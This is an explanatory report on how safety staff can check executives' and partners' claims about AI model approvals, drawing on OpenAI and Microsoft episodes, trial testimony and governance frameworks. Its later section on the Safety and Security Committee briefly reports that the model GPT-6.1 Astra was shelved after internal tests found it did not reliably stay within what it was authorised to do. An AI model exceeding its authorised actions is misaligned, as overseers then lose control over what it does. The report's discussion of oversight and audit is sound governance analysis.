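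## Checking what executives and partners say about approvals

Sharing information with safety staff helps only if the information is true. When a safety lead is told that a committee has approved a model, or that the lawyers have exempted it from review, the claim often comes from someone who wants the launch to go ahead. Three times in 2022 and 2023, people at OpenAI discovered that a safety approval was missing or in doubt. No established account ties these episodes to a particular release date, but the checks used to verify an approval would also work on a claim about a partner's deadline.

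Some of the evidence is sworn testimony from Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had improperly become a for-profit company. A jury in Oakland heard the witnesses described below in May 2026 and rejected the suit, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 19 May 2026). The verdict ended the dispute over OpenAI's change of structure, but it didn't establish who had told whom what about approvals. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers had an interest in making Altman look dishonest. Most of the other evidence comes from one reporter, Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

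### How the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to work

OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board, which was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, was supposed to review new models before either company released them. Neither company appears to have published a charter for the joint board, so outsiders have to infer its rules from disputes about them.

The Deployment Safety Board apparently considered individual features as well as whole models, since it approved one GPT-4 enhancement without approving two others. Its authority extended to Microsoft's products, because people at OpenAI regarded an unapproved Microsoft test as a breach. Exemptions must also have seemed possible, since someone said the lawyers had granted one. It is unclear who sat on the board, how they voted, or whether a faster version of an approved model needed a new review.

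Its methods were still developing. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until late 2023, said in her deposition that they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to The Verge's live coverage by Lopatto (2026). Toner also compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test for safety. This body's approval therefore proved that it had reviewed the model, but was weaker evidence that the model was safe.

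### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the unreleased GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found approval for only one.

This account comes from Hagey, who relied on insiders. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an extract from her book. *OpenAI #12*, a newsletter post by thezvi that is strongly critical of Altman, gives the same numbers from her Wall Street Journal article. An auditor should count all of these as one source.

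The missing approvals don't show what Altman knew. He could have misunderstood a colleague, or assumed that approval of one enhancement covered the others. Toner judged his conduct in general more harshly. In 2024 she said he always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this the four directors who fired him "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2024).

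It mattered that Toner checked all three enhancements. If she had checked only one at random, she would have had a one-in-three chance of picking the approved one and being reassured. Checking any two would have exposed the problem.

### The test in India

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had cleared it. Altman did not tell the directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. One of them reportedly learned of the test from an OpenAI employee.

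Accounts differ on Altman's part in Microsoft's test. thezvi writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to run it, which implies that he knew beforehand. The summary of Hagey's book extract says only that he failed to report it, so he might have learned of it after it began. An auditor would need the messages between OpenAI and Microsoft to find out when he knew.

At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers tried to distance the company from OpenAI's internal quarrels. Lopatto joked that whenever they questioned a witness, they asked some version of "And Microsoft wasn't there?" That is a reasonable question about a conversation between OpenAI executives, but it doesn't address the complaint about the India test, which Microsoft ran.

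The test may not have been very dangerous. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI and testified at the trial, reportedly thought that the model used in India posed no great risk. thezvi is more worried, and speculates that records of the chatbot's behaviour could have entered the training data of later models and permanently affected those models. Even if Campbell is right, the Deployment Safety Board was supposed to judge the risk before the test.

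The directors were unlikely to discover such a test themselves. Natasha McCauley, another director at the time, testified that OpenAI's non-profit structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed, according to the Piedmont Exedra. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". thezvi's summary of Hagey also says that Altman did not tell them about ChatGPT before its launch. If so, the directors were at level 0 on the access scale, even though they could have stopped the release.

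### The GPT-4 Turbo exemption

The best evidence is a video deposition by Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. She testified that Altman told her that year that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. The lawyer asked whether she understood Altman to be telling the truth, and she said "No," according to a copy of The Verge's report posted on techyes (2026). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

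Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to her testimony quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). She then sent the model to the Deployment Safety Board for review.

Murati's testimony is sworn, first-hand evidence of what Altman and Kwon each told her, but it can't establish what Kwon had told Altman. Their accounts could differ without anyone having lied. For example, a lawyer might say that the agreement with Microsoft doesn't strictly require a review, and an executive might repeat this as "legal says we don't need one". However, *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when Murati was asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and answered "not always". She now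 runs another AI company, but she didn't present herself as a safety whistleblower and called her criticism "completely management related".

Accounts also differ on whether the review took place before the release. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, which conflicts with Murati's account. David Schizer, an expert on non-profits whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But Schizer was told to assume Molo's facts were true, so his opinion is not evidence that they were.

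Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, included the episode in a 52-page memo that he sent to the independent directors before they fired Altman. In an October 2025 deposition, he said that Murati had supplied all the screenshots in that part of the memo and that he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had wanted it to, and he said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo therefore adds little to Murati's testimony.

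At the trial, Altman said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The Daily Journal reported that under cross-examination he said he typically told the truth, had told the occasional lie, and had heard people call him deceptive. These reported answers are general, and none explains what he said about the enhancements, the test in India or the lawyers.

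| Episode | What the directors or Murati had been told | What they found | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 enhancements, late 2022 | All three had approval | One approval | Hagey's reporting from insiders |
| Test in India, late 2022 | Nothing | Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without approval | Hagey's reporting; Altman's prior knowledge is unclear |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Lawyers had exempted it | Kwon's account differed from Altman's | Murati's sworn testimony; Musk's lawyer disputed that a review took place |

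### Checks that worked

The easiest check is to ask for the approval document, which also avoids mistakes in retelling that can happen even when nobody has a reason to mislead. For example, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributed the chaos to Musk, apparently by mistake. A safety lead who receives an approval should check that it names the right version and feature, because approval of the basic model is easily mistaken for approval of everything built on it.

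If no document exists, the safety lead should ask the person said to have made the decision. Murati did this when she asked Kwon, whereas Sutskever relied on Murati. If five colleagues all heard about an exemption from the chief executive, their accounts are no better evidence than one colleague's. The question should be open, such as "What did you decide about this model, and why?", because a busy lawyer might say yes to "You cleared this, didn't you?" without checking which model was meant. The safety lead should get the answer in writing.

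Neither check would have uncovered the test in India, because nobody had made a claim about it. To find an unannounced deployment, someone has to get a list of what the partner is running and compare it with the approvals. Suppose that in the invented phone launch, the phone maker lists five uses of the model and the developer has four approval records. The use without a record turns out to be a trial with 2,000 customers in one city. The safety lead can then stop or review it.

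The partner might also leave a use off its list, so the developer should check the total against a separate record. If the listed uses account for 38 million requests in a month and the servers handled 40 million, the other 2 million need an explanation. A small test could still go unnoticed within an approved use, so staff also need a way to report one straight to a director. The directors found out about the test in India because an employee told one of them.

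These checks work best when they are routine. If a company requires the document for every launch, a safety lead can ask for it without accusing anyone of lying. At OpenAI in 2023, Sutskever distrusted Altman so much that he sent his memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. A junior evaluator would find it hard to go to the directors about a missing approval.

### A sample approval record

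A company could use one short record for each approval. This example covers the phone launch, in which the handset goes on sale on 20 May.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint (a code that changes if anyone alters the file) |
| Approved use | Answering questions and making payments of up to $50 on the phone maker's new handset |
| Uses not covered | Larger payments, other products, and any customer trial before 20 May |
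| Users | About 40 million owners in 12 named countries |
| Who runs it | The developer, on its own servers, with the ability to withdraw it within an hour |
| Evidence | Five test reports, each with its date and authors |
| Tests shortened or dropped | One, with the reason and the name of the person who accepted the risk |
| Decision | Approved, provided that the owner confirms every payment |
| Decided by | The names and votes of the reviewers, 14 May |
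| Exemption | None |
| What reviewers knew about the date | The date from 2 April; the phone maker's terms from 6 May |
| When it lapses | If anyone changes the model, its tools or the payment limit |

The person who grants an exemption should personally record the rule and the reasons. An executive could still say that the lawyers had exempted a model, but anyone could look for the lawyer's own entry. In Murati's case, Kwon would have had to write down his view before anyone relied on it.

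The field on what reviewers knew lets an auditor work out the reviewers' access level without relying on anyone's memory. It needs only the dates when reviewers learned each fact, so the record can circulate without revealing the terms. The safety lead should keep the records where directors can read them and any change to an entry leaves a trace.

### When the partner has its own copy

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually enforce its review by refusing to switch on the service. A partner with its own copy can switch it on despite the developer's internal rules. The partner might also use an early version that the developer never finished testing, add its own tools, or remove a filter. The developer's test results would then describe a different system, and the developer's staff might not see the partner's logs.

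A joint body such as the Deployment Safety Board addresses part of this problem, because both companies agree to wait for its decision. But Microsoft could still give users in India access to GPT-4 without that decision. A stronger safeguard would be a technical lock, where the developer delivers the model encrypted and releases the key only after approval. Once the partner has the key, though, it may be able to use the model for something else, so the contract still matters.

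The contract should define deployment broadly, or a partner may honestly believe that a small test doesn't count. A clause could read: "The partner will not make any version of the model available to anyone outside its named test team, in any country or for any period, without an approval record covering that version and use." The contract should make an exception for returning to an earlier approved version in an emergency, since waiting for a signature could prolong the harm.

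The contract could also require the partner to:

- send the developer's safety lead a monthly list of every version in use, with the countries and number of users
- let an auditor compare that list with its logs
- report any unapproved use within two working days to both the safety lead and a named director, and suspend it until the review is complete
- accept a later delivery date, without a penalty, if the review isn't finished.

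Reporting to a named director matters because a chief executive who hears of a breach may not pass it on. At OpenAI today, that director could be a member of the Safety and Security Committee. The delivery term matters because a developer that pays for every late day has a reason to treat a missing approval as a formality. The partner will probably want something in return, such as a deadline for the review, so that the developer can't use safety as an excuse for being late.

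A partner that is also a competitor may object to revealing its tests, so the developer can share the monthly list only with safety staff and an auditor.

Even a good clause may go unenforced if the developer depends on the partner. Microsoft supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and invested $10 billion in it in 2023, soon after the test in India. There is no evidence that this affected OpenAI's response to the test, but a developer in that position would think hard before suing. The developer has more bargaining power before it hands over the model, so the safety lead should see the draft contract before that happens.

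## Writing access into a company's own rules

Unless a rule requires disclosure, a safety lead sees a draft contract only if somebody decides to share it. OpenAI's published rules don't give the people who test a model, or the group that advises on its release, any clear right to know the commercial reason for a release date. The closest provision is the power of the board's Safety and Security Committee to demand information, but the committee has to know what to ask for.

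The three OpenAI documents that matter most are the Frontier Governance Framework, the older Preparedness Framework, and an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), who supervises charities in the state. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach. In the agreement, the attorney general accepted, on certain terms, OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter. The nonprofit was to keep control of it.

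The table adds one provision from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it covers contracts.

| Provision | Who has the right or duty | What it covers | Does it include the reason for a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, section 5.1 | Any employee | On request, a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation | No |
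| Same framework, Appendix B | Safety Advisory Group | "relevant reports and all other relevant materials" | Arguably, where the reason affects risk |
| Same framework, Appendix B | Safety and Security Committee | Reports and information it requires from leadership for oversight | Yes, if the committee asks and needs it for oversight |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, section 2.5 | The company | Safeguards that take account of the release and distribution strategy | No |
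| OpenAI, safety update of September 2024 | Safety and Security Committee | Briefings on safety evaluations for major releases | No |
| California Attorney General, paragraph 10 | The committee's chair | For-profit board meetings and much of the information its directors receive | Only if it reaches that board |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, 2025 versions | Responsible Scaling Officer | Review of major contracts for consistency with the policy | Only if it is in the contract |

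### The Safety Advisory Group

Members of the Safety Advisory Group could argue that a partner's contract is among the "other relevant materials" they review. The argument is strong for the list of tools in the phone launch, because the group has to judge whether the safeguards suit that deployment. It is weak for the $30 million penalty, because under section 4.2 of the Preparedness Framework the group bases its judgement on the model's abilities, the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already create.

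The group also needs to hear about changes of plan. OpenAI applies the framework again when a significant change in how it deploys a model makes the earlier reports out of date, for example when it lets customers retrain the model or adds significant new features. The group decides doubtful cases, but only if someone brings them to it.

Even if members read the whole contract, they could only advise, and under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". There is a reasonable case for this rule, since a committee that could stall forever could block a release without ever giving its reasons. But the rule also lets leadership release a model while the group is still waiting for an answer about the date.

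The framework allows a fast-track review only in the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops quickly, so a waiting partner isn't grounds for one. An auditor who finds that the group hurried a review just before a launch should ask what the sudden risk was.

Employees can report suspected breaches of the framework through OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy. But an evaluator who never learned why a model was due in May would probably have nothing to report, because no provision required anyone to explain the date.

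### A right needs someone to hold it

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team shows how a reorganisation can leave no one holding a right of access. According to TNW, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI's denial appeared in August 2026. TNW also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its own article.

Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, issued in May, lists the "Head of Preparedness" among those who may propose changes to it, but neither side's account makes clear whether anyone still holds that post. If the framework had also given the Head of Preparedness the right to read partner contracts, staff might not have known in August who to send them to.

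The new arrangement could improve access in one respect. TNW pointed out that placing risk specialists inside existing teams puts their analysis next to the engineering, and a specialist there may hear early that a partner wants a new tool. Either way, a rule on access should give the right of access to a role, such as "the person responsible for the safety assessment of this model", and state who gets that right if the company abolishes the role.

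### The committee's power to delay

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power than the advisory group. Paragraph 11 of the agreement with the California Attorney General lets the committee require protections, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Under paragraph 9, a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit is to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the for-profit's actions on safety and security.

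OpenAI has not published that contract, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and policy staff at two advocacy groups that have criticised the restructuring. Outsiders therefore can't tell how OpenAI defines a safety and security matter. The definition might cover a promise to deliver a model by 20 May, or OpenAI might treat that promise as ordinary business until the release review begins.

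Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He would not tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one (O'Brien, 2025). Not For Private Gain quotes him as testifying at the Musk v. Altman trial in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which had ended up delaying the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

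Kolter's testimony is first-hand, but he was describing his own committee, and the published extracts don't name the delayed models or give the reasons. His account suggests that the committee can move a date just by asking a question, but it doesn't show whether members knew what the delays would cost or why the company had wanted the original dates.

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra has the same limits. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI has given the same general reason, so it did drop a planned date because of a safety result. But neither account explains why OpenAI had chosen October, whether a partner was waiting, or how much of this the evaluators knew. They might have known every commercial detail,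 or just reported a worrying result and left the rest to executives. A date with no contract behind it would also be easier to drop, so the case is weak evidence of what a company would do if it faced a $30 million penalty.

### May directors consider the cost?

Paragraph 8 of the agreement could also affect what executives tell the committee. On safety and security issues, the for-profit's directors must not consider shareholders' financial interests. They must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same rule applies to the committee's own decisions.

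Since members aren't allowed to weigh the penalty for delay, an executive could use this as a reason not to tell them about it. That would avoid the kind of bias that forensic scientists worry about, but it would also make the rule hard to enforce. Suppose executives recommend releasing the phone maker's model on 20 May with one test unfinished. Committee members can ask whether the $30 million influenced the recommendation only if they know about it. Otherwise, they may take the recommendation as a purely technical judgement.

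Paragraph 8 probably limits the grounds for a decision, not what directors may know. The committee could limit any bias by having information disclosed in sequence.

### What "full observation rights" give Kolter

Reports have described Kolter both as having "full observation rights" on the for-profit's board and as a "non-voting observer" there. Only "full observation rights" appears in the agreement with the California Attorney General. "Non-voting observer" is still a fair description, because the committee's chair must not be a director of the for-profit and so has no vote on its board.

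Paragraph 10 gives the chair three things:

- the right to attend all meetings of the for-profit's board and its committees
- all information "regularly shared" with that board
- any additional information shared with that board that relates to the safety and security of AI.

This is broader than safety evidence. If the directors receive a monthly report on sales and partnerships, the chair receives it too. But there is a gap between the second and third items. Suppose the sales team in the phone launch sends the directors a single paper about the handset deal in February. The paper isn't a regular report, and the company may not think it relates to safety, so the chair might not receive it. The chair could still attend the meeting and hear the directors discuss it. If management signed the deal without going to the board, paragraph 10 would give the chair no information about it.

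A director would be in a stronger position than an observer. Gasaway and Winter explain in *The Board Observer* that the law generally gives directors of a Delaware company unrestricted access to its information, whereas observers get only what their contract allows. These contracts often exclude trade secrets and other sensitive material. They often exclude legal advice too, because a company that shares it with an observer usually loses the right to keep it confidential in court. A partner's contract terms could easily fall into one of these categories, especially if a lawyer wrote the paper explaining them.

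Gasaway and Winter, partners at the law firm Skadden, were writing mainly about investor-appointed observers. Kolter is unusual because he is a director of the nonprofit that controls the company and owes duties to the nonprofit and its mission. The agreement also lists no exclusions, but the company might add some in the documents that implement it, so an auditor should ask for those too.

The remedies also differ. A director of a Delaware company can ask a court to order access if the company refuses it. Kolter did not sign the agreement with California, so a dispute over paragraph 10 would be between the attorney general and OpenAI.

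Kolter, who chairs the committee, may have a weaker right to the for-profit's information than the other three members. They also sat on OpenAI's board when O'Brien reported on the committee in November 2025, and Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that Kolter was still the only person on the nonprofit's board who was not also a director of the for-profit. The other members can therefore demand papers as directors, but they owe duties to both organisations.

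The same trade-off will apply to the next independent director. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a requirement similar to California's, under which, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, must serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named the second director when the advocacy groups reported in September, about a month before the deadline. That person will be freer of commercial interests, but California's agreement gives observation rights only to the committee's chair. Unless OpenAI extends those rights, the new director could know less about a launch than anyone else on the board.

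### From the boardroom to the evaluators

None of these documents requires the committee to pass on what it learns. OpenAI's 2024 update said the committee would receive briefings from company leadership and have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, but those channels mainly carry test results up to the committee. If the chair heard the phone maker's terms at a February board meeting, before the company had made the promise, the chair would be at level 4 on the access scale, while the evaluators could remain at level 0 until May.

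The chair could help them without revealing anything, for example by asking in March whether the test plan covered payments. But the chair would first have to notice that a commercial detail matters to a test. The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the for-profit. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the public benefit corporation was the part that ensured safety.

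OpenAI may have given the committee help that it has not announced. Paragraph 13 of the agreement with California would also let the nonprofit obtain such help. The for-profit must supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. One or two analysts who read both the contracts and the test plans would probably help the evaluators more than another briefing for the directors would.

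### Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic comes closer to giving a safety official a right to see commercial terms. Under the versions of its policy in force in 2025, the Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and release decisions and reviewed major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. An officer who did this for the phone launch would have read about the two free weeks and the $30 million. But the policy did not require anyone to tell the evaluators what was in the contract. It also didn't cover reasons that never appear in a contract, such as a rival's launch.

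The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under the same versions of the policy, the trust received the company's release decisions and the safety reports behind them, which again is safety evidence rather than commercial information. The trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, and its best route to commercial information is through them, since they have a director's access.

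Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so an auditor should take the officer's duties from the version in force when the company set the release date being audited. The auditor should also check whether the rewrite kept the review of contracts.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was a dedicated executive in charge of risk, on which Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. The researchers credited only two other companies, G42 and Cohere, with anything similar, so OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had no such post in their frameworks at the time.

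These scores measure written commitments, which a company may ignore, and a company that scored zero may still tell its safety staff everything. The scores also don't directly measure access to commercial reasons. But a right to read contracts is easiest to give to a named official, and most of the companies had not described such an official. Readers can apply the test in the table above to the current framework of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI by checking who may demand information, from whom, and whether the right extends beyond test results.

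### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company follows its own rules. They normally report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they examine can't suppress their findings. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the 12 companies zero on involving internal auditors in managing AI risk. They argue that in other high-risk industries, such independent checks help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

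Internal auditors are well placed to check access because they can usually read confidential contracts without a new agreement. For each of the last six launches, they could compare when the company made its promise, when testing began, and when the safety lead learned the terms. They could then investigate any launch where the lead learned the terms after testing began.

At OpenAI, the auditors could report to the for-profit's Audit and Risk Committee. The agreement with California requires this committee and allows only independent directors to join it. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committee exists. It would also belong to the for-profit, whose directors have to consider a share listing, so the auditors should send anything about safety to the Safety and Security Committee too.

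### An oversight board for internal deployment

Commercial pressure can also affect when a company starts to use a model internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could pull further and further ahead of its competitors. That would be a strong reason to start using a new model early, even if no customer had asked for it.

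Two proposed bodies, an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team, would together supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's policies through technical monitoring and human review. The company would also share information about each system with security-cleared employees and government agencies before using it internally.

The proposal lists the system's abilities, evaluations and safety measures, the same kind of evidence that OpenAI's staff can already request. A company that adopted the proposal could easily add the planned date and the reason for it. If the research division wanted the model by Monday to avoid leaving $2 million of computing time unused, the overseeing board would then know that a week's delay would cost the company a fairly small amount.

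The board would add another approval to a process that already has several. A small company might do better to give the same duties to its existing release reviewers.

### A model clause

A company could add this clause to its safety framework. It gives the safety lead the full terms and lets the lead decide how to share them.

1. Before the company promises a release date to anyone outside it, or announces one to staff, the executive responsible will give the safety lead a written statement. The statement will set out the date, every significant reason for it, any promise the company has made or plans to make, and the cost of a delay of one week, two weeks and one month.
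2. The executive will also describe how customers will use the model, including its tools, its expected number of users and whether the company can withdraw it. The evaluators will receive this part before testing begins.
3. The executive will report any change to the statement within one working day.
4. The safety lead will decide which safety staff learn the commercial terms, and when. The lead may discuss them with any member of the board's safety committee without asking permission.
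5. If a law or contract prevents the company from telling the safety lead something, the general counsel will record the provision that prevents it and tell the safety committee that the company has withheld a fact.
6. The release review will not begin until the safety lead confirms in writing that the statement has arrived. If the statement turns out to be wrong in a way that could affect the assessment, the reviewers will reconsider their decision.
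7. If the post of safety lead is empty, these rights pass to a named deputy.

In the phone launch, the head of sales would have had to write the statement in February. The safety lead would then have reached level 3 before the company made its promise, early enough to ask for a later date. Level 4 would have required an invitation to the meeting.

People who want to avoid the clause have several ways to do it.

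| How someone could evade it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|
| Calling the date a "target" or a "window" | Cover any period in which the company expects to release the model |
| Giving a true but empty reason, such as "strategic importance" | Let the safety lead reject a statement that names no person, promise or event |
| Agreeing the deal orally and writing the statement later | Have internal auditors compare it with emails and calendar entries |
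| Describing the launch as a preview or a minor update | Cover any new access for people outside the company |
| Sending every commercial paper through a lawyer and claiming that it is confidential legal advice | Require the facts in a separate document |
| Appointing a safety lead who never objects | Give the safety committee a say in hiring and dismissal |

None of these remedies works if executives can waive the clause, and the history of the Preparedness Framework gives some reason to worry. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt further development of any model with Critical cyber abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI placed Astra at that level in September 2026 without having published the update. The critics gave OpenAI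 credit for slowing training and preparing a new version of the framework, but regarded the safeguards as improvised. A promise to explain release dates would be less prominent than a promise to halt development, and easier to set aside in a busy week.

Where a company puts the clause therefore matters. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to the Preparedness Framework, though the board can reverse it. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI commits to publishing them with its reasons within 30 days. The Safety Advisory Group can propose these changes, so it could propose the clause without waiting for an executive.

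The clause would be even stronger in the contract that gives the committee its approval right. OpenAI must promptly send the California Attorney General any material amendment to that contract, so executives could not quietly remove the clause. But evaluators would probably never see the contract, so OpenAI should repeat the clause in the framework they use.

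## Access required by law or checked by outsiders

A company can delete a right of access from its own rules but not from the law. However, neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the frontier AI laws of California and Illinois expressly entitle safety staff to know why a model has its release date. New York's law doesn't appear to either. The state laws help mainly when a company has already published a promise to explain its dates. California can fine a large developer for breaking such a promise, and from 2028 Illinois will require an outside auditor to check whether the developer kept it.

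### The EU's Code of Practice

By August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had signed the voluntary Code, according to the European Commission's list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers release decisions, and Meta refused to sign.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It doesn't appear to have publicly used these powers to ask why a release date was chosen, so how far the Code reaches is still open to argument.

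Measure 8.1 affects who is likely to hear about a contract. Samwald and colleagues let the heads of research and product manage the risks their own work creates, but want a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, to monitor how they do so. That executive must not also run research or product development. The Code presumes that a company with this arrangement complies, so other arrangements might also be acceptable.

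The separation makes the chief risk officer more independent but can leave that officer less informed. In the phone launch, the head of product would probably know about the handset in February, because the product team has to build the assistant. The chief risk officer would depend on someone passing on the news, and Measure 8.1 doesn't give anyone that job.

The measure gives research and product development as examples of work to keep separate, but not sales. A company might therefore try to put one person in charge of both risk and partnerships. That person would know every term of the phone maker's contract and would also be responsible for meeting it. The Commission would have a good argument against the appointment, because the Code lists a model's distribution strategy as a possible source of risk.

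The best argument for a right of access rests on Measure 8.2. Under this measure, the board oversees the resources of everyone responsible for managing risk, including "access to information and knowledge". Operational teams can have such responsibilities, so the measure may cover evaluators. Readers are also supposed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A safety lead could argue that a team can't choose sensibly between two unfinished tests without knowing whether the release date can move.

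The company could answer that the resources only have to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing risk. On that reading, Measure 8.2 supports telling evaluators how customers will use the model, but not what a delay would cost. Appendix 3.2 gives more direct support for telling them about customer use. The chief risk officer has a stronger claim to know the cost of a delay, because the officer must judge whether commercial pressure shortened the tests.

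Both sides could also cite Measure 8.3, which concerns a healthy risk culture. One of its examples is letting staff challenge decisions about risk, and they can hardly challenge a decision to release on 20 May if they don't know what prompted it. Another is giving assessors enough independence to remain unbiased, which a company could use as a reason to keep the contract from them. These are only examples, so neither creates a right. The measure also lists anonymous staff surveys, and a company that runs one could easily ask safety staff when they learned the last release date.

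### What the company tells the AI Office

The Code comes closest to addressing commercial reasons in its rules on the Model Report, which a company sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company describes how it decided to proceed and whether input from external actors informed the decision (Measure 7.2). Its safety framework must also describe any process through which such input, including from governments, influences whether the company proceeds (Measure 1.1).

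The US government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 seems to fit this wording. A phone maker that insists on 20 May is also an external actor, so its demand arguably belongs in the report. The company could reply that Measure 7.2 is about whether the risk was acceptable, and that the phone maker influenced only the timing. That reply is good if the tests finished as planned, but poor if the company dropped a test to meet the date.

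Measure 7.2's wording on external input doesn't cover some commercial reasons. A company that launches early to beat a rival, or to use chips it is already paying for, hasn't received input from anyone.

If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report with the account of the decision without delay. The company can't redact the Model Report for commercial reasons, although it can remove sensitive commercial information from any summary it publishes. The Code doesn't expressly entitle evaluators to read the full report.

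Measure 7.3 may be more useful to someone checking access afterwards. It requires the Model Report to describe the access and other resources that the company gave its evaluation teams, so the AI Office could ask whether the teams were told the release date and the reason for it. Measure 10.1 also requires the company to keep track of "key decisions" in its risk assessment, which plausibly include a decision to shorten a test. The company must keep its descriptions of the tests for at least ten years, but it is less clear whether this period applies to the decisions.

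### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

They must also publish each model's release date, its intended uses and summaries of their risk assessments. They don't have to explain the date, and they can publish all this on the day of release, which is too late to help the people testing the model.

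The framework has to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The company chooses how much detail to give, and a framework that doesn't mention commercial deadlines could probably still comply, although a safety lead could argue that an honest description would include them.

SB 53 is much more useful once a company has promised access in its framework. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer in the phone launch had put the model clause on access in its framework and then hidden the phone maker's terms from the safety lead, the attorney general could sue. Publicly claiming to follow the clause would add to the developer's risk, because the law bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable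 and made in good faith.

The deterrent is fairly weak. The penalty for late delivery in the phone launch is $30 million, thirty times the maximum fine for one violation, and only the attorney general can seek the fine. The developer could also remove the clause, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Cautious lawyers have a reason to leave the clause out from the start, because a company that makes no commitment about release dates can't be fined for breaking one.

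### Whistleblower protection

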